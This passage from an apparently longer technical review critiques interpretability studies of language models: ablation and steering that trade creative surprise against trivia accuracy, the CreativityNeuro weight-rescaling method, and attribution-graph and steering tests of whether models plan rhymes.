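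The claim about accuracy is less vulnerable because the trivia questions weren't used to choose the ten components. If ten ordinary components each had a 5 percent chance of beating the random control, at least one would do so 40 percent of the time, at least two 9 percent of the time and at least four 0.1 percent of the time. If a component could beat the control on either of two sets of questions, the last figure would rise to about 1 percent. Chance is a poor explanation if the nine components with published examples are the ones that beat the control.

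If the components that failed to beat the control really do affect creativity, a component can support creative writing without noticeably interfering with factual answers.

### What the corrected answers have in common

The published examples suggest that the components do not each suppress a separate piece of knowledge, because removing different components can correct the same error. Qwen first said that the 2006 World Cup took place in Italy, and removing any one of three quarter blocks changed the answer to Germany. When Llama was asked where the largest volcano in the solar system is, removing either of two heads changed its answer from Venus to Mars. The models may have given the right and wrong answers nearly equal probabilities, so that many small changes could switch the answer.

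Ablations can also make correct answers wrong, so a gain in accuracy is the difference between corrected and newly wrong answers. Suppose an ablation corrects 60 of 2,000 answers and makes 40 others wrong. Accuracy rises by one point, with a standard error of half a point, which is barely significant. Comparing the result with random ablations is therefore more informative than listing the corrected answers.

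Some corrections change an answer's form more than its facts. When asked how many members Nigeria's House of Representatives has, Llama began "Nigeria has a unicameral", but after an ablation it answered "360 members". Asked when the New Model Army was created, Qwen went from "1645" to "1640s", which was correct only because the question asked for a decade. Glazer and colleagues found that average answer length barely changed, but an answer can become more direct without becoming shorter.

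The scoring rule is also unclear. The paper describes it as an exact match with an accepted answer, but the corrections include "8 champagne bottles" where the reference answer is "8". If longer answers can count as correct when they contain the right one, accuracy partly depends on phrasing.

The wrong answers are mostly closely related to the right ones. Greedo is another Star Wars alien, Italy won the 2006 World Cup, and the Runaways were Joan Jett's earlier band. A model that tended to make large jumps in meaning would probably give stranger answers. These errors look more like failures to choose between similar candidates, so the same component may affect the surprise of a story and the errors in a quiz for different reasons.

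### Steering toward and away from creativity

Glazer and colleagues also built a steering vector from the difference between creative and standard writing, using 50 sets of cue words. Positive strengths push the model toward creativity and negative ones away from it. The table shows percentage accuracy on TriviaQA and surprise on the short stories.

| Steering strength | Llama accuracy | Llama surprise | Qwen accuracy | Qwen surprise |
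|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −2 | 54.2 | 0.039 | 50.0 | 0.058 |
| −1 | 51.1 | 0.047 | 49.5 | 0.072 |
| 0 | 50.2 | 0.051 | 45.0 | 0.079 |
| +1 | 46.2 | 0.053 | 37.5 | 0.078 |
| +2 | 44.0 | 0.057 | 33.8 | 0.083 |

Steering away from creativity raised accuracy by 4.0 points in Llama and 5.0 in Qwen, and cut surprise by about a quarter in both. Steering Qwen toward creativity at a strength of 2 lowered its accuracy by 11.2 points and raised surprise by only 5 percent. At a strength of 1.5, both models' stories scored slightly lower on surprise than they did without steering. The paper's claim that a higher strength consistently raises creativity is therefore too strong. Its graph rescales both measures to the same range, which hides how small the rise in surprise is.

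The sample may also be smaller than the 2,000 questions it appears to be. Every published accuracy for Llama in this experiment matches a whole number of correct answers out of 225, and every one for Qwen matches a whole number out of 400, which would be an unlikely coincidence with 2,000 questions. If these are the real sample sizes, Llama's gain of 4.0 points is only nine more correct answers. The full range in accuracy from a strength of −2 to +2 is better evidence than the gain at any one setting. That range is 10.2 points in Llama and 16.2 in Qwen.

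An effect in both directions is hard to attribute to general damage, because damage would normally lower accuracy whichever way one steered. A simple change in randomness can't explain it either. The models answered the factual questions with greedy decoding, so making the probabilities more even or less even would not change any answers. It could change how surprising the stories are, though, because the models sampled those at a temperature of 0.7. The two columns for each model could therefore reflect different effects of the same vector.

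The vector may simply switch the model between fiction and factual writing. A model steered toward fiction may add a description to its answer or start telling a story, and the scoring may then count the answer as wrong. The published check of answer lengths covers the ablations but not steering. Repeating it for steering and having people grade the answers would show how much of the fall in accuracy comes from wrong facts.

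### The angle between the two directions

Glazer and colleagues built another vector from the difference between hallucinated and correct answers. Its cosine similarity with the creativity vector was 0.74 in Qwen and 0.69 in Llama. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would typically have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, but vectors computed from a model's activations are not random. The hallucination and creativity vectors could both reflect some broad property of the text, such as its style or how predictable its words are.

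As a control, the researchers compared a sentiment vector with the creativity and hallucination vectors. The cosine similarities were −0.07 and −0.13, respectively, in Llama, and −0.46 and −0.39 in Qwen. The paper describes these values as near zero or negative and concludes that the alignment is specific to creativity and hallucination.

A negative cosine is not evidence of specificity, however. The sign depends only on whether one subtracts negative texts from positive ones or the reverse. With the opposite choice, Qwen's creativity vector would have a cosine of 0.46 with the sentiment vector, so the two clearly overlap. One can calculate how much of the main result this accounts for by removing the sentiment direction from both vectors. With a for the creativity–hallucination cosine, b for creativity–sentiment and c for hallucination–sentiment, the new cosine is

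(a − bc) / √[(1 − b²)(1 − c²)]

This is (0.74 − 0.18)/0.82, or 0.69, for Qwen, and it stays at 0.69 for Llama. The control therefore doesn't show that the alignment is specific, but sentiment explains little of it. Other properties might explain more, and the same calculation would work for vectors that represent fiction, answer length or uncertainty about the next word.

The creativity vector also depends on the cue words, though perhaps only partly. A vector from 40 of the 50 sets had a cosine of 0.97 with the full vector in Qwen and 0.96 in Llama. These values are high partly because the full vector includes the same 40 sets. If the sets had nothing in common, a vector from N of them would have an expected cosine of about √(N/50) with the full vector, which is 0.89 for 40 sets and 0.32 for five. The published values for five sets, 0.54 and 0.48, are well above 0.32, so the sets share a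 direction. Comparing vectors from two separate groups of cue words would measure stability better. Independent noise tends to lower the cosine between two vectors, so instability is unlikely to have produced the creativity vector's alignment with hallucination.

### Tests of divergent thinking

Glazer and colleagues steered the models on the Alternative Uses Test (AUT) and the Divergent Association Task (DAT) to see whether the vectors affect more than stories. They used the creativity vector and a factuality vector, each in both directions.

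| Model and test | No steering | Away from creativity | Toward creativity | Away from factuality | Toward factuality |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen, AUT | 10.08 | 9.81 | 10.51 | 10.97 | 9.95 |
| Llama, AUT | 19.29 | 16.24 | 28.57 | 22.38 | 18.33 |
| Qwen, DAT | 68.10 | 65.45 | 73.67 | 70.61 | 60.68 |
| Llama, DAT | 74.65 | 70.60 | 74.36 | 74.53 | 74.15 |

Steering away from creativity lowered all four scores, and steering toward it raised three. Llama's AUT score rose by 48 percent, but Qwen's rose by only 4 percent. Qwen's 5.6-point gain on the DAT may only reflect more random word choice. The drops from steering away from creativity are harder to explain this way, since more random word choice would tend to raise DAT scores.

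These results weaken the objection that the vector affects only storytelling, but the factuality results add less independent support than they seem to. If the factuality direction is roughly the reverse of the hallucination direction, steering away from factuality by one unit also moves the activations about 0.7 units toward creativity, so we would expect similar effects on the AUT and DAT. To test what is distinct about factuality, one could remove the creativity direction from the factuality vector and steer with the remainder.

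### Whether creativity requires hallucination

Glazer and colleagues call the trade-off a structural property of how the models represent and generate text. That conclusion holds only if their measures capture creativity, and surprise is a narrow measure of it. A story about a stamp collector scores higher if one sentence describes how bananas ripen, even if that sentence adds nothing to the story. A quiet story with an original premise may score low because each sentence follows naturally from the last. *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (2024), the source of the three-word task, measured novelty, diversity and complexity as well as surprise.

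A component that made a model wander off topic could raise surprise and cause factual errors without contributing to creativity. Ranking components on CS4 as well partly guards against this, because CS4's judge also assesses coherence. But CS4 has its own bias, because its composite score multiplies coherence by the share of constraints satisfied. Banerjee and colleagues treat this score as a measure of convergent creativity, but a component that scores well on it may mainly help the model follow instructions.

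The other half of the trade-off is also narrow, because a wrong answer to a trivia question differs from an invention that goes beyond what anyone knows. In *Beyond Noise*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues study output that existing evidence can neither confirm nor refute. They separate creative synthesis from groundless fabrication, and found creative synthesis in only 4.7 percent of this output. A method that suppressed only groundless fabrication would therefore remove little of what they count as creative.

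Some ablation and steering interventions in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B make short answers more accurate and stories less surprising, but other ways of reducing errors might not make a model less creative. Chain of Verification, for example, raised divergent scores in most of the models that Banerjee and colleagues tested. Running it on the same trivia questions and story prompts would show whether a model can improve on both measures at once.

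Glazer and colleagues suggest that future models could keep creative and factual computation more separate, for instance by routing the two kinds of request differently. A simple version, possible with current models, is to apply the ablation only to factual questions and leave the model intact for stories. This would keep the accuracy gain without changing the stories, provided that the model could distinguish the two kinds of request. A historical novel or a speculative scientific proposal would be harder, because it needs both accurate facts and invention.

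## Rescaling weights to change divergent thinking

Researchers can also strengthen individual weights, whereas ablation removes whole components. *CreativityNeuro*, published in July 2026, tries to improve divergent thinking this way. Its method, also called CreativityNeuro, selects weights that matter more for creative prompts than for plain ones and multiplies them by a constant. The method doesn't require further training or any collecting or grading of creative writing examples.

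### How the method selects weights

The importance score comes from pruning, which shrinks a network by setting its least useful weights to zero. A large weight can matter little if its input is always small, and in large models a few inputs are about 100 times the typical size. Sun, Liu and colleagues therefore scored each weight by multiplying its size by the size of its input, a method called Wanda (*A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, 2023). When they removed the lower-scoring half of the weights in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 67.1 to 67.0 percent. Removing the smallest half of the weights instead lowered it to 60.9 percent.

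For the weight w(i, j), which carries input j to output i, CreativityNeuro uses the score

S(i, j) = |w(i, j)| × Σ |x(j)|

where x(j) is the input and the sum runs over every token of every prompt in a set. The researchers compute the score once for ten creative prompts and once for ten plain ones. Within each layer, they take the weights in the top share ρ for the creative prompts, drop those that are also in the top share for the plain prompts, and multiply the rest by 1 + α. The selected weights are called the mask.

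The study used six pairs of prompt sets. One pair contrasts requests for unrelated nouns with requests for closely related nouns, and another contrasts unusual uses of a brick with common ones. The shortest pair contains instructions such as "Surprise me" and "Be precise". The model reads these prompts without answering them, so the scores reflect how it processes a request for creativity, not how it produces an original answer.

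For example, suppose a layer has two inputs, two outputs and four weights. The inputs have sizes 1 and 3 on the creative prompt and 2 and 1 on the plain prompt, and ρ is 50 percent, so each top share contains two weights.

| Weight | Input | Creative score | Plain score | Result |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | Top share for plain only |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | Top share for creative only: in the mask |
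| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | In neither top share |
| −0.8 | 2 | 2.4 | 0.8 | Top share for both |

Only the weight of 0.5 is in the mask, and with α at 0.5 it becomes 0.75. If both inputs are positive, the output it feeds rises by 31 percent on the creative prompt, from 2.4 to 3.15, and by 11 percent on the plain prompt, from 2.3 to 2.55. The change is permanent and applies to every prompt.

The weight of −0.8 has the highest creative score, but it stays unchanged because it also matters for the plain prompt. In real layers too, the method leaves out the weights that matter most for creative prompts if they also matter for plain ones. A weight has the same size under both sets of prompts, so only its input can make it specific to one set. For each input that is relatively more active on creative prompts, the mask selects the weights that are large enough to pass the creative cutoff but too small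 to pass the plain one. In the example, this range for input 2 runs from 0.5 to just under 0.8.

### The mathematical precedent

*Math Neurosurgery* (Christ, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) had already used this score and subtraction to find weights for mathematics in five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Setting the selected weights to zero destroyed the models' ability to solve grade-school math problems, but hurt reading comprehension and general knowledge only about as much as removing random weights did. Multiplying the selected weights by 1.01 to 1.1 raised scores on such problems by 4 to 17 percent.

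Christ and colleagues also rescaled random weights, which helped in some models too. *CreativityNeuro* reports no such control, and no test of whether removing the selected weights makes a model less creative. It also used much larger multipliers than they did, from 1.1 to 3 in its main search. Rescaling any weights that much could therefore account for some of its gains.

### Results on the Divergent Association Task

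The study tested six instruction-tuned models: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, and Microsoft's Phi 3.5 mini (4B) and Phi 3 medium (14B). It reports scores on the Divergent Association Task (DAT) as percentiles of human scores, averaged over three temperatures and the six models:

| Method | Mean percentile |
|---|---:|
| Rescaled weights | 94.1 |
| Activation steering, vector from scored DAT lists | 93.9 |
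| Prompting with creative examples | 87.9 |
| Activation steering, vector from the creative and plain prompts | 87.8 |

Using the study's human mean and standard deviation, the 94.1st and 93.9th percentiles correspond to DAT scores of about 88.8 and 88.7, and the 87.9th to about 86.1. Rescaling and the better form of steering therefore score almost the same, and both score over 2.5 points higher than prompting.

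The researchers chose the settings on the DAT itself. They tried four values of ρ, four of α and six pairs of prompt sets, which makes 96 combinations per model, and added smaller values of α for two models in which the larger ones proved too strong. They reported results for the best combination and mentioned no separate sample for the final score. If the scores of single lists have a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of 96 equally good combinations, each with 360 lists, would appear about 0.65 points better than it is. Choosing the best of the study's eight steering strengths would add only about 0.37 points. The difference of about 0.28 points is larger than rescaling's 0.1-point lead over steering, so that lead is not evidence that rescaling works better. The effect of choosing the best settings is far too small to explain rescaling's lead over prompting.

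More random word choice is harder to rule out as an explanation. The researchers varied the usual sampling settings, such as the penalty for repeating a word, and none matched the rescaled models, which is evidence against randomness alone. But they tested temperatures only up to 1.2, and a large multiplier may flatten the next-token probabilities more than that. Comparing rescaled and original models whose next-token probabilities are equally random would settle the question.

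### Repeated words

On average, an unmodified model's ten most frequent words made up 25.5 percent of its output on the DAT. "Galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the 30 most common words in all three model families. GPT-5.4 also produces "quasar" often.

Rescaling cut the share of the ten most common words by 10.2 percentage points, to about 15 percent, and steering cut it to 18.9 percent. The study counted each version's own top ten, so replacing one set of common words with another would not by itself lower the figure. Vocabulary entropy rose by 0.59 nats with rescaling and 0.40 with steering, equivalent to increasing the number of equally common words by 80 and 49 percent.

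Both methods made longer answers more varied on tasks that had not been used to choose the settings, but which method had the larger effect depended on the task. The study measured the average embedding similarity between answers from the same model, where lower similarity means more varied answers. On the Alternative Uses Test (AUT), steering reduced similarity by 6.6 percent and rescaling by 2.4 percent. On the Task Task, which asks for new game-show challenges, rescaling reduced it by 5.5 percent and steering by 3.0 percent.

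### Ratings by 720 people

The researchers then had people rate answers generated with the settings that had worked best on the DAT. Raters judged AUT answers on originality, surprise and usefulness, and Task Task answers on creativity and originality. To account for differences in how people use rating scales, the researchers converted each rating into the number of standard deviations it fell above or below that rater's average.

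One rescaled model suggested turning a book into a giant marimba by hollowing out its pages and gluing in strips of wood. Raters scored this idea 1.12 standard deviations above average for originality and 0.42 below average for usefulness.

The average effects of rescaling, as differences in standard deviations (Cohen's d), were:

| Task and rating | Average effect |
|---|---:|
| AUT, originality | +0.36 |
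| AUT, surprise | +0.43 |
| Task Task, originality | +0.40 |
| Task Task, creativity | +0.24 |

These effects are modest. If they are standardized by the spread of single ratings, an answer from a rescaled model would score higher on AUT originality than one from the original model about 60 percent of the time.

Usefulness fell on the AUT. The researchers consider this predictable because the unmodified models' more original answers already tended to be less useful. Given the correlation of −0.49 between the two ratings, a rise of 0.36 in originality should come with a fall of about 0.18 in usefulness. A larger fall would mean that the answers had become less useful than others of equal originality.

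To check for this, the researchers measured the volume of the three-dimensional space of ratings that lies below the best answers. A larger volume means better combinations of originality, surprise and usefulness. The volume was 15.2 percent larger for the rescaled models, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.18). The results show more original answers, but not that the models got better at being original and useful at once, which most definitions of creativity require.

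The number of raters also makes the study look larger than it is. The 720 people were divided among six models, two tasks and two methods, so 30 judged each comparison. Between them, they rated 40 answers, 20 from the modified model and 20 from the original. The paper states that every answer received ten ratings, which would take 400 ratings, but 30 people rating ten answers each give only 300.

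Twenty answers are a small sample of what a model can write. If the answers' true ratings have a standard deviation of 0.7, the difference between two versions has a standard error of 0.22 from the choice of answers alone, however many people rate them. The study's significance tests don't account for this variation because they treat only the raters as a sample. Results for single models, such as the effect of 0.61 for Phi 3 medium on Task Task originality, are therefore uncertain. The overall direction is more certain because originality on the AUT rose in all six models, which would happen by chance one time in 64.

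### What transfer shows about the mechanism

If a change chosen to raise DAT scores also improves other creative tasks, it probably acts on something the tasks share. Favouring rare nouns, for example, could raise DAT scores but would not help a model find a new use for a fork. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) presents a method for learning which parts of a model matter for a behaviour, and similarly treats transfer across related benchmarks as evidence that its results generalise.

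Steering matched rescaling on the DAT but did not reliably improve human ratings on the other two tasks. *CreativityNeuro* takes this as a sign that changes to weights generalise better than changes to activations. However, the two methods also used different data. The researchers built the steering vector from the difference between high- and low-scoring DAT lists, so it may well encode features specific to such lists. They built the weight masks from prompts about creativity, some of which asked for stories or jokes.

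The steering vector built from those same prompts would have been a fairer comparison. It did worse on the DAT, and the researchers did not test it with human raters. The difference in transfer could therefore come from the examples used to build each method rather than from whether the method changes weights or activations. With only 30 raters for each comparison, it is also unclear whether the two methods' effects on the ratings differ.

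Steering was also only a partial failure, because it made AUT answers more varied than rescaling did. The vector seems to increase variety in a way that carries over to new tasks, but without making individual answers more original to human readers. Output diversity and originality can evidently have different causes inside these models.

The evidence that rescaling has a general effect is better, but that effect could be one of several things. The prompts for all three tests include explicit requests for originality or creativity, such as "think outside the box" in the AUT prompt. Rescaling may have made the models respond more strongly to such requests, which would fit the way the researchers chose the weights. It may also have produced a more flamboyant style that raters found surprising. Researchers could test the first possibility by giving the rescaled models prompts that do not mention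 creativity, and the second by rewriting all the ideas in the same plain style before people rate them.

Some of the transfer may also have been between more similar tasks than it appears. The prompts about uses for objects include a request for unusual uses of a brick, which was one of the three AUT objects, so the AUT was not a new task for any model whose best mask came from that set.

Christ and colleagues ran a stronger test for mathematics. They used one set of problems to find the weights, removed those weights, and tested the models on eight other tasks. Performance fell sharply on the three mathematical tasks but mostly held steady on the other five. An equivalent test for creativity would remove the weights in the mask and check whether originality on the AUT falls while summaries and translations do not get worse.

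### Where in the network the change acts

The researchers also rescaled only some of the layers and repeated the DAT. When they started from the end of the network, they had to rescale 51 percent of the layers on average to recover the full gain. This ranged from the last 8 of 28 layers in Qwen2.5 7B to the last 26 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. When they started from the front, they had to rescale 78 percent of the layers to recover 95 percent of the gain. The best single layers recovered 50 to 72 percent of the gain.

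They conclude that the effect is concentrated in later layers and requires several of them to work together. The first conclusion fits the figures. The second is less clear, because a single layer can deliver up to 72 percent of the gain. The layers may instead be substitutes for one another in raising the score, and a random disturbance could behave the same way.

The percentages are also imprecise. In Qwen2.5 14B, rescaling all 48 layers, starting from the front, produced 94 percent of the full gain. This is the same change as the full rescaling, so the 6 percent difference must be noise from drawing a new set of lists.

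### The separability test

To test whether the gain in divergent thinking came with a loss of factual accuracy, the researchers gave the models 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and repeated this with five random seeds. Accuracy fell by 3.13 percentage points on average.

They then tried to avoid the loss by protecting the weights that MMLU depends on. They scored every weight on 20 MMLU questions and removed the top-scoring share from the mask, which roughly halved it. Accuracy fell a further 0.71 points, and the DAT percentile rose a further 1.33. If divergent thinking and factual recall used different weights, accuracy should have recovered while the DAT gain stayed.

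It is more certain that the score did not recover than that it fell further. The 0.71-point difference is 2.7 standard errors from zero if the five seeds used different questions, but may be only 1.2 if they reused the same 500. Both figures assume that one answer in ten changes between right and wrong when the smaller mask replaces the larger.

*CreativityNeuro* concludes that divergent thinking and factual reasoning share mechanisms and cannot be separated in the weights. This is plausible because single weights often serve several functions. It would also fit the ablation results for Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, in which some components that seemed to support creative stories interfered with factual answers.

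The halved-mask result doesn't fit this reading well, though. If rescaling lowered MMLU accuracy by changing weights that both abilities need, then leaving alone the half of the mask that scored high on MMLU should have reduced both the accuracy loss and the DAT gain. It reduced neither. The remaining weights all had low scores on the MMLU questions, yet rescaling them lowered accuracy by 3.84 points in total. Even if the two abilities do share weights, the score did not identify the shared weights that matter for MMLU.

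The other reading is that the score does not track a weight's function. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) explains that Wanda minimises a quantity made up of squared weights and average squared inputs. This quantity covers the output of one layer, but not what later layers do with that output. A weight that adds a large constant with no effect on the answer can therefore score higher than one that carries a small signal that decides it.

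The score also treats each weight separately. Suppose an output is 2x(1) − 2x(2) and both inputs equal 1, so the output is 0. Multiplying both weights by 1.5 leaves the output at 0, but multiplying only the first raises it to 1. Removing a weight from the mask can therefore make a disturbance worse, which may be what happened when the researchers protected the MMLU weights. Some pruning methods account for correlations between inputs, and Sun and colleagues show that their score is a simplified version of one such method.

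Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, give further reason to doubt that the score finds a fixed set of weights for an ability. They used it to look for the weights behind refusals of harmful requests in four models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, repeating the search with each of ten datasets. Of the weights selected with any dataset, 55 to 72 percent were selected with all ten. When they excluded the weights important for ordinary requests, this overlap fell to between 25 and 37 percent.

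CreativityNeuro uses the same kind of subtraction. The weights left after it lie between two cutoffs, where a small change in the inputs can move a weight in or out of the mask, which may be why the overlap dropped. Christ and colleagues found about 95 percent agreement between masks for mathematics, but they compared two samples from the same datasets, with at least 100 examples each. CreativityNeuro uses ten prompts on each side. Comparing its six masks for each model would show whether "Surprise me" and a request for unrelated nouns lead to the same weights. If they led to different weights and both raised DAT scores, the gain would not depend on one particular set of weights.

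The success with mathematics is the best argument against dismissing the score altogether. The same procedure found weights whose removal destroyed mathematical ability but largely spared other abilities, and rescaling them did not meaningfully reduce MMLU performance. But the multipliers were at most 1.1, so the MMLU loss in CreativityNeuro may come from the strength of the change rather than any special connection between creativity and facts. Rescaling an equal number of random weights by the same factor as in CreativityNeuro would show how much of the 3.13-point loss is explained by strength alone.

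A better score would measure how a weight affects the model's output. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) removes one weight at a time and measures how much the next-token probabilities change. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) points out that doing this for every weight in a large model takes too much computation, so researchers commonly train a mask that marks the important weights. Weights can also be scored by how the training loss responds to each one, but in Li and colleagues' tests, one such score, SNIP, selected weights even less consistently than Wanda did.

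Researchers could repeat the separability test with a mask trained directly to preserve MMLU accuracy. If accuracy recovered and the gains in originality remained, the apparent entanglement would have come from the Wanda score. If every mask that protected accuracy also removed the gains, there would be a much stronger case that accuracy and originality share machinery in these six models.

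## Testing whether a model plans or improvises a rhyme

A model can plan or improvise the second line of a rhyming couplet. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a planner first picks a rhyme such as "rabbit" and then writes a line that leads to it. An improviser writes "His hunger was like a starving" and only then picks a word that fits both the sense and the rhyme. Both can produce the same couplet, so the text doesn't reveal which procedure the model used, but the network's internal representations should differ. A planner should represent "rabbit" before it writes the second line, and changing that representation should change both the last word and the words leading up to it. In an improviser, "rabbit" should affect only the choice of the last word.

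Whether a model plans or improvises a rhyme, it needs the sound of the first line's last word. A model that improvises has to look up that sound when it chooses the rhyme, so an experiment that alters the stored sound will change the rhyme in either case. Only a representation of the rhyming word before the model writes it, or an effect on the middle of the second line, points to planning.

### Attribution graphs

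Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied the carrot couplet in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They used attribution graphs, which map the steps a model takes to produce one output token on one prompt. Each node is a sparse feature, and each edge shows how strongly one feature drives another.

The features come from a transcoder, which has the same encoder-decoder structure as a sparse autoencoder but takes the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output. Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, which also contribute to the predicted outputs of later blocks.

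To build a graph, researchers replace the MLP blocks with the transcoder and add an error term for whatever it fails to predict, so that the result matches the original model on that prompt. They also hold fixed where each attention head reads from and how strongly each layer rescales its input. The effect of one feature on another's input is then linear:

edge(s → t) = z(s) × (d(s) · g(t))

In this formula, z(s) is the activation of the source feature, d(s) is its direction in the decoder, and g(t) is the gradient of the target's input at the point where the source adds its vector. For example, if a "rabbit" feature has an activation of 4 and d(s) · g(t) is 0.5, the feature adds 4 × 0.5 = 2 to the target's input. If everything else adds 1, the "rabbit" feature supplies two thirds of the total.

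A graph cannot explain why a head reads from a particular token, because the method holds the attention patterns fixed. It also includes error terms that have no interpretation. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat their graphs as hypotheses and test them by changing features in the original model. They report that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

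### The carrot and the rabbit

Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of planning in the graph for "rabbit", although they had expected improvisation. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline, the token that separates the two lines. The "rabbit" features later promoted that word at the end of the second line.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also tried suppressing the features for both "rabbit" and "habit" while injecting a feature for "green" taken from another poem, at one token at a time. The final word changed only when they intervened at the newline.

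The planned word also affected the words before it. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which suit the phrase "like a starving rabbit". This is evidence that the model chose words to lead up to its rhyme, although the "rabbit" and "habit" lines differ only after "His hunger was".

In a wider test, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended in the injected word 70 percent of the time. This was probably 35 of 50 attempts, since 70 percent of 25 is not a whole number. After a first line ending in "gentle light", the model wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". The injection overrode the rhyme, but the line still made sense. After a line about a bot named Claude, the model wrote "who tried to be helpful and green", which prepares the reader much less well for the last word. The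 success rate is based only on last words, so it doesn't measure how often the rest of the line adapted.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. In the other poems, the transcoder may have lacked features for the planned words, or the model may not have planned the rhyme.

### Forward and backward planning

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) divides planning into two conditions. In forward planning, an internal representation causes the model to produce a particular word later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write words that prepare for that word. For example, a model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from producing "Austin". But the next word would be "is" whatever the capital was, so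 this would be forward planning only.

Being able to read a future word from the activations satisfies neither condition. Hanna and Ameisen showed this by having models continue a children's story with a sentence that introduced an animal. In Llama 3 8B, a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted the animal with a score of 0.6 to 0.7 out of 1 in nearly all layers. They then replaced that token's activations at every layer with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. Every model they tested produced the other animal in fewer than 10 percent of cases.

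*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) presents a largely automated test for planning. A feature counts as planning if it promotes a later word and if subtracting it early on changes the next token and at least one token between that and the later word, and removes the later word from the output.

They gave the carrot line to the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature passed the test. Features for the sounds in "grab it" and for compulsion, as in "had to grab", together favoured "habit" only at the last token. The same method did find planning in the model's Python code. In one program, Gemma wrote a comma after a list's name because it was about to specify sorting by the second element. Suppressing a feature for the upcoming "1" made Gemma close the bracket instead. Because the method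 can detect planning in this model, the negative result is more informative, although it comes from a single couplet.

### Planning and model size

Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They began with a task that requires planning only one word ahead. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", a model has to anticipate the noun before it produces "a" or "an". The two smallest models always produced "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model produced "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that required it.

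Features for words such as "accountant" helped cause the choice of "an". Setting them to zero made correct uses of "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made "an" more likely in cases a model had got wrong. Multiplying the same number of randomly chosen active features did not help, so the improvement depended on which features were amplified.

Hanna and Ameisen tested couplets using 985 first lines. The 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme for about 60 percent of them. Its attribution graphs mostly showed it looking up the rhyme sound late. Near the end of the second line, features that detect an approaching line ending made attention heads read the sound from the end of the first line. Amplifying these features early in the second line made the models rhyme more than two tokens too soon, and sometimes repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

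The researchers then suppressed the original sound at the end of the first line and amplified the sound from another couplet. The largest model switched to the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time. The researchers count this as forward planning, but a model that improvised would also switch, because it would use the same sound to find a rhyme.

The test for backward planning was more demanding. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from the original line and from the line written under steering, then kept steering the model as it completed each one. The new rhyme was equally likely in both, so steering had not led the model to write a line that better set up the new rhyme. They conclude that the models show little backward planning across a whole line.

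A minority of the graphs contained features for a specific upcoming word, such as "night" just before the phrase "in the night". The researchers amplified such features while the models continued ordinary stories. At most 10 percent of the continuations contained the word, remained coherent and adapted the preceding words to fit it. This is weak evidence for planning over short phrases.

### Steering 23 models

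Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) were more positive in *What's the Plan?*, concluding that implicit planning is universal and appears in models as small as 1 billion parameters. They studied 23 Gemma, Qwen and Llama models of up to 32 billion parameters, using ten rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "light". For each family, they used 85 first lines to compute the average activations for steering vectors and 20 others as tests. With 50 completions per test line, each condition had 1,000 couplets.

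They added each vector at only one token, either the last word of the first line or the newline. Steering at the last word worked in all the models, and in most of them the new rhyme appeared about as often as the original one did without steering. Steering at the newline had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the first line and the last word of the second, such as "trick" in "And stood for years, enduring every trick". The model then filled in the missing word. If the rest of the line had prepared for the rhyme, this word should belong to the right rhyme family more often than chance. It did in every model, and lines written under steering led to their new rhymes at similar rates.

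The result shows that the words before the rhyme carry some information about it, but it doesn't show how early the model began preparing the rhyme. In the four couplets that Maar and colleagues analysed in detail, the steered and unsteered endings differed only in the last two to five words. One line began "And stood for years, enduring" and ended in either "every trick" or "sun and rain". A model could produce either ending by choosing a short phrase near the end of the line, as in the "in the night" cases in Qwen3. The steering vectors may also change a line's topic as well as its sound, since many words that rhyme with "light", for example, concern light or darkness.

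In Gemma 2 9B, the researchers traced much of the effect to two attention heads. For the line about the house, steering raised the score difference between the two endings from −2.6 to 5.48. Patching only the two heads' steered outputs into an unsteered run raised it to 4.61, which is 89 percent of the increase from steering. This share ranged from 59 to 93 percent across the four couplets.

Steering towards a particular word worked less well than steering towards a rhyme family. Steering a line to end in "night" rather than "light", or the reverse, changed the probability of that ending by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. These models therefore seem to represent the required sound more strongly than a specific word.

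### What the newline contains and what the model uses

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) asked whether the rhyme can be predicted from a model's activations at the newline and whether the model uses that information there. They trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on 200 more. In all three model families, the rhyme became easier to predict from the newline than from the next token as the models grew. In Gemma 3, the difference in accuracy rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion.

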